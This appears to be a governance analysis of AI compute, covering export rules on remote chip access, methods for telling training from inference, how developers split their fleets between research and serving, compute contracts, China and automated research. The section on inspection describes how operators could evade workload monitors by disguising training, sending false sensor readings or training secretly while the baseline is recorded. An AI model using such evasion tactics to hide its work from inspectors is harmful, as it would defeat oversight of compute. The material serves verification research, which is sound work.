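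A company could also try to serve users from many small data centres that each stay below the limit. Requests are independent, so the sites don't need fast connections to each other, whereas the chips in a large training run must exchange updates constantly. This would work only if BIS did not treat several sites running the same model as sharing work.

BIS exempted only one type of use, commercial recommender systems. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department said the systems used by online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems that suggest products or content based on purchases, searches and demographics. A company that relies on the exemption has to notify BIS and can't use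 the rented capacity for anything else.

The exception will be hard to check. Large recommenders are transformers too, so a data centre operator can't identify one just by seeing that its customer is training a transformer. It could look at the customer's code and data, which customers rarely allow, or take the customer's word.

The rule may face legal challenges too. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

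### Can an inspector tell training from inference?

Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs while allowing inference, so enforcing them would require telling the two apart. Rules that require cloud companies to report customers' large training runs raise the same problem, because the companies have to know what their customers are doing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers first check the number and type of chips a customer rents, because frontier workloads are so large that providers can ignore nearly all others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) says that frontier training keeps chips steadily near their peak throughput and produces recognisable patterns of communication between them. These signs fit pretraining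 best. A customer could split a run between several cloud companies to stay below a reporting limit, so each company would need to recognise training on its own chips.

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and therefore about three times as much energy. Researchers have recently tested whether monitors can detect the difference.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. When they disguised the training, accuracy averaged 95.2% against unfamiliar disguises, but fell to between 43% and 87% against disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread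 over several chips was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

This method works only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the machine could send an inspector false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari say chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It relied mainly on the distinctive pattern in the current when the chip updates the model's weights. They also tested it on training disguised to avoid detection. After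 learning from examples of other disguises, it caught at least 99% of training under three of four new ones, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a test for the weight update raised that last figure to at least 98%.

Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to finish a hidden run, which is a serious burden for a run on 100,000 chips.

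*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tried a different approach. The operator declares its work, and the inspector records the GPU's supply current while that work runs. Any departure from the recording raises an alarm, so the inspector doesn't need to anticipate every way an operator might disguise other work. On a test day with one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

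The recording is the weak point, because if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Leaving out some legitimate work is an obvious mistake, since the monitor then raises constant alarms.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly flagged 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs. Suppose 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are secretly being used for training. A single check at those rates would flag about 990 of them and about 3,000 others, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Repeated checks would help, and so would Kimpson's method of raising an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row.

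All three studies were small in scale. Gargiulo and Kulp tested models of 4 to 21 billion weights and Kimpson tested one of 168 million, each on a single chip, while Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips. Nobody has published a similar test in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. Measuring a whole building's power use might add useful evidence, since chips in a large training run work in step and their power peaks coincide.

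### Inference that belongs to research

Even with a perfect classifier, an agreement that restricts training but allows inference would have a larger problem, because chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning look the same in power readings as chips answering customers.

A large amount of research could pass as inference. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating one, but if chips run at 30% utilisation in training and 10% when producing attempts, the two take equal chip time per token. If the developer also produces four attempts for every one it trains on, 80% of the chip time in reinforcement learning is inference. The developer could produce the attempts in an ordinary serving data centre and send them to a much smaller site for the weight updates.

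Generating synthetic data, using models to supervise other models, and running coding agents for a developer's staff are also inference. On AI 2027's figures for 2026, an agreement that allowed all inference would let the leading developer use about a quarter of its chips for research, in addition to whatever training the agreement permitted.

A limit on research compute would therefore have to go by who the work is for:

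research compute = total capacity − capacity serving outside users

Inspectors could estimate total capacity from chip sales, site visits and electricity use. To measure how much of that capacity serves customers, they would have to check that requests come from outside the company and then estimate how many chips those requests need. They could compare a sample of requests with billing records, though this would raise privacy concerns. A developer could overstate its customer use by routing its researchers' requests through a partner company.

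Company accounts are not precise enough for this purpose. The earlier estimates of the computing power Anthropic used to serve its models in the first half of 2026 differ by 215,000 H100e, depending on how the company accounts for idle chips. At 35% utilisation, that much computing power could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 78 days. An agreement would have to specify who is responsible for idle chips and what those chips may be used for at night.

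A limit on a developer's total capacity would be much easier to check, since inspectors would only have to count chips. But the developer would choose what to cut, and one that favours research as strongly as Anthropic did in 2026 might serve fewer customers and leave its research almost intact.

### Compute inside machines

Computing power in robots and cars is the hardest to count because the chips are spread over millions of machines that owners move, resell and scrap, whereas data centres are few, large and fixed in place. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for AI governance generally leave out consumer hardware. Tesla's cars could hold about 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025, and a register of data centres would not include any of it.

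Leaving out on-board chips makes little difference to rules on training. These chips have slow memory and no fast connections to one another, so a developer could not use a million parked cars to train a frontier model. The 12 million TPP in the American rule on remote access equals about 750 H100s or 1,450 of Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computers, but the robots would pose far less risk than the H100s linked together.

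The computing power used to train robot models in data centres is easier to count, and it is approaching the thresholds. If Epoch AI's trend for the largest robot models continued, their training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP in about August 2026. But the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so regulators would have to decide whether a model that controls many kinds of robot counts as general-purpose.

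## What does the division say about who is ahead?

An AI developer's research compute is a better guide to how quickly it can improve its models than the size of its whole chip fleet, which people often use to rank developers. The fleet includes the chips that answer customers' requests, and those do not improve the next model. Research compute depends on how the developer divides its fleet as well as on the fleet's size.

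### Research compute at the end of 2025

By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year, and press reports imply that Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research. If those shares also hold for chips:

OpenAI: 1.74 million × 50% = 0.87 million H100e for research

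Anthropic: 1.19 million × 60% = 0.71 million H100e for research

Anthropic had 68% as much total computing capacity as OpenAI, but 82% as much research compute. OpenAI's capacity has grown about four-fold a year. At that rate, its lead was equal to a little over three months of growth in total capacity and less than two months in research compute.

Both estimates depend on fleet sizes and research shares that are uncertain. With the shares fixed, the 90% intervals for fleet size imply 0.63–1.09 million H100e of research compute for OpenAI and 0.51–1.03 million for Anthropic. Conflicting reports of OpenAI's inference costs are consistent with a research share of 42–64%, and 50–70% is a reasonable range for Anthropic. Including the uncertainty in the shares widens the ranges to about 0.61–1.24 million for OpenAI and 0.48–1.06 million for Anthropic.

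If each of these ranges covers 90% of a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, there is about a one in four chance that Anthropic had more research compute than OpenAI, and about a one in twelve chance that it had more compute across the whole fleet. The errors may not be independent, because OpenAI is the source of both companies' power figures. If it measured both in the same way, a mistake about what the figures cover would shift both estimates together, and Anthropic's chance of being ahead would be smaller.

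The spending gap was wider. Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute in 2025, though a year's spending is not directly comparable with year-end capacity. So OpenAI probably had more research compute than Anthropic, but probably not more than twice as much. A more precise comparison isn't possible.

The useful figure for each of the other three developers is the share of its fleet it would have had to use for research to match OpenAI's 0.87 million H100e.

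| Developer | Fleet, end of 2025 | Research share needed to match OpenAI | Evidence on the actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 55% | About 63%, if Epoch AI's rough figure of a million H100e for research is right |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 73% | About 60% of 2025 spending |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 87% | None published |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Over 100% | None published |

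DeepMind may therefore have had the most research compute, even though OpenAI's median fleet was larger. SpaceXAI could not have matched OpenAI even by closing its products to the public.

Research compute is still only an input to model quality. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic fell behind OpenAI and others in practical model quality in the third quarter of 2026. He says people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, Anthropic fell behind despite its faster growth in compute spending.

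### Customers and experiments share the same chips

A developer can quickly change how it divides its fleet. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's own software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A developer's total fleet is therefore the upper limit on its research compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have doubled its research compute by serving no users, and Anthropic could have raised its own by two-thirds. A developer that thought a few months' lead would be decisive might move some of its compute from users to research, as the leading developer does in the AI 2027 scenario.

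This would be expensive, because customers pay for much of the research. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is about $4.50 for each dollar spent on serving. The average probably overstates what one more customer would bring in, but the margin is wide. The income from using a chip to serve customers for a month could pay for several months of research on similar chips.

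Anthropic orders most of its capacity far in advance, so today's revenue mostly buys next year's research compute, but moving a chip from research to serving customers slows research immediately. Short-term rentals shorten the delay but cost more. A developer that devotes a shrinking share of its compute to research may therefore be building up its future research.

### Contracts for future capacity

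Contracts show how much capacity a developer has arranged, but not how it will divide that capacity. Tom's Hardware added up the deals that Anthropic named in its October filing and got $782–807 billion. Other early counts were lower. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential draft. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

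Anthropic later published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the first figure leaves out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts. Tom's Hardware included most of those payments in its sum, which falls to $637 billion without them. Roughly $250 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore come from deals that the October filing did not itemise, later changes or costs such as lease interest.

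The next table lists the largest deals with fixed amounts or stated maximums. The figures are from Tom's Hardware, except for Google's contract, for which Rijo reports a later, higher value.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
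| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | If Nscale misses its targets or breaches the contract |
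| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion can end if Lambda does not secure its site in time |

AdValorem's newsletter *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports second-hand that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be cancelled. That leaves about three-quarters firm, close to the 80% that Reuters reported for the earlier draft.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is the easiest to end and one of the first to deliver capacity. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Either side can end it by giving notice, and SpaceXAI might want its chips back because it is also a frontier developer. Anthropic's position in 2027 is therefore less secure than the size of its commitments suggests, though most of the capacity due after 2030 is firmly committed.

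According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the payments match the expenses Anthropic records, $70.7 billion would cover about 2.4-fold growth in its quarterly compute bill over the year. Continued four-fold growth would bring the year's total to about $101 billion, so Anthropic would need another $30 billion of capacity. The contracts are better read as a minimum for its compute spending, because Amodei has said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts.

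Anthropic's minimum spending is high, though, because its commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, that spending would correspond to revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times the current rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and warns that demand for Anthropic's products may be close to saturation. Customers have committed far less money to Anthropic than it has committed to its suppliers. Kahn puts the revenue still due under customer contracts at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. If they did, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers most of the money, and could use the idle chips for research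 until its cash ran out.

The public figures for OpenAI's plans are mainly totals. It intends to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would supply about 14.5 million H100e, almost exactly what AI 2027 forecast for its leading developer in late 2027. Outsiders can't judge how firm these plans are, because OpenAI's filing for its share sale is confidential and it has not published its cancellation terms.

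If Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill only matched its third, it would spend about $28.7 billion in 2026, or 57% of what OpenAI plans to spend. If spending then grew four-fold a year at Anthropic and three-fold at OpenAI, Anthropic would catch up in almost two years. If Anthropic also spent two-thirds of its total on research and OpenAI spent half, their research budgets would be equal after eleven months. This illustrates how much the split matters, but it is not a forecast, because OpenAI's research share for 2026 is unknown and Anthropic's contracts alone don't support four-fold growth.

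### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A developer behind the frontier can copy what has worked. Denain and Wu list several ways. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, competitors study how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it, and simply knowing that something is possible helps a company focus its effort. A follower can also distil a stronger model by training on its answers.

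A follower that copies should need to spend less on research for each dollar of final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $10.40 on research compute for each dollar of final runs, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. MiniMax therefore seems to have needed less than half as much research as OpenAI relative to its final runs, and Z.ai only about a fifth less.

MiniMax's result depends on its video models, however. Without them, the 90% interval for its final-run share is 6.4–23.5%, which easily includes the figures for both OpenAI and Z.ai. The share is also a crude measure of copying, because a follower that runs many failed experiments or has to build its software from scratch will have a low share even if it copies every idea it can.

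There is better evidence of the copying itself. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, more than it accuses DeepSeek or Moonshot of collecting. If each exchange produced between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the exchanges would have cost between $650,000 and $6.5 million at $50 per million tokens, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Denain and Wu also mention, as very weak evidence, that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. It could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

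Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI laboratories that trained models on its answers (distillation). That is $1.7–2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion revenue over nine months. Only part of this can be for distillation, but serving customers helps a developer's rivals while also paying for its own research.

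Copying reduces a follower's costs, but it can't make up for a very large gap in compute. OpenAI's research budget was 35 times MiniMax's, and its final runs cost about 15 times as much. Still, in May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. If methods improve threefold each year, a developer with a fifteenth of the compute would be about two and a half years behind on compute alone. A follower with a smaller lag must be gaining from better methods or from other companies' models. Neither helps much once the follower reaches the frontier, because it has nobody left to copy.

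### China

Chinese companies' share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 came to about one million H100e, less than OpenAI used. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even if rented chips had made up a third of China's total, as the Institute for Progress expects by the end of 2027, China would have had about 1.5 million H100e.

Nobody has published estimates for individual Chinese developers like those for the five American ones. The best evidence is the financial accounts of two publicly listed companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. At $2 per H100e-hour, their spending on research compute in 2025 would pay for an average of about 11,000 H100e at MiniMax and 21,000 at Z.ai. OpenAI probably averaged about 450,000 for research that year, or 20 to 40 times as many. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance may have far more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai,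 but they don't publish comparable figures.

A country's total computing capacity is an even poorer measure of who is ahead than a company's. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model the competition between countries and assume that a country's AI power depends on this total, though they also propose counting its frontier models. The total includes chips used for recommenders, cloud customers and factories. The five leading developers use 38% of the world's running chips. If China's frontier developers used the same share of its one million H100e, they would have about 380,000 among them, less than half of what OpenAI used for research alone.

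Chinese-made chips, such as Huawei's, could change how developers divide their compute between research and customers, as well as how much they have in total. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and uses 40,000 of them to serve customers. If it buys 40,000 H100e of domestic chips and moves its customers to them, its research compute rises by two thirds, from 60,000 to 100,000, while its total compute grows by only 40%. This works even if the domestic chips are bad at training, as long as they run finished models reliably.

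Counting Chinese-made chips in H100e may overstate how much computing power they add, because the unit doesn't account for the quality of their memory, connections and software. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would increase Chinese companies' one million H100e by about 60%, so Beijing seems willing to accept a smaller total for now to get a supply that Washington can't cut off.

### Do chips limit automated research?

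If AI agents can do most of a researcher's work, the developer with the best agents might pull ahead of rivals with more chips. Anthropic expects something like this. Rijo reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement.

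The main objection is that agents still have to test their ideas on chips. Suppose that a share *s* of the time a research project takes goes to work that agents can do *a* times as fast, and the rest to waiting for experiments on a fixed number of chips. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *a*)

Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If *a* is 45 and experiments take half of the time, research is only 1.96 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could at most double its speed. If experiments take a tenth of the time, research is 8.3 times as fast.

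The formula assumes that extra work can't replace chips. Those who expect a large acceleration disagree, because agents could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and predict results from smaller tests. In a simple alternative formula, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. A 45-fold increase in labour then makes research 6.7 times as fast with the same chips, and the speedup has no upper limit. But lines of code overstate research labour, so both formulas probably overstate the effect.

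Which formula is more accurate depends largely on how big experiments have to be. If a developer's research compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it can run 4.2 times as many experiments of a fixed size each year as it did the year before. But if useful experiments have to grow five-fold a year, as the largest training runs do, the number it can run falls by 16% a year. The developer could then test fewer ideas each year, even though agents would be producing more.

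Agents can also get more from existing chips by reducing the time that experiments waste. Raising utilisation from 15% to 30% would double the useful compute for experiments, but a developer can make that gain only once. AI 2027 accounts for the limit and still forecasts a large acceleration, because the leading developer in its scenario moves much more of its compute to experiments.

No public data separates the contribution of agents to model improvement from that of chips. Anthropic's research compute grew about five-fold in a year, so its models would probably have improved faster even without better agents. Chips seem to be the scarcer input for now, since Anthropic kept most of its compute for research while turning away profitable customers. It would have had little reason to do that if agents could replace experiments. However, some of that research compute runs the agents.
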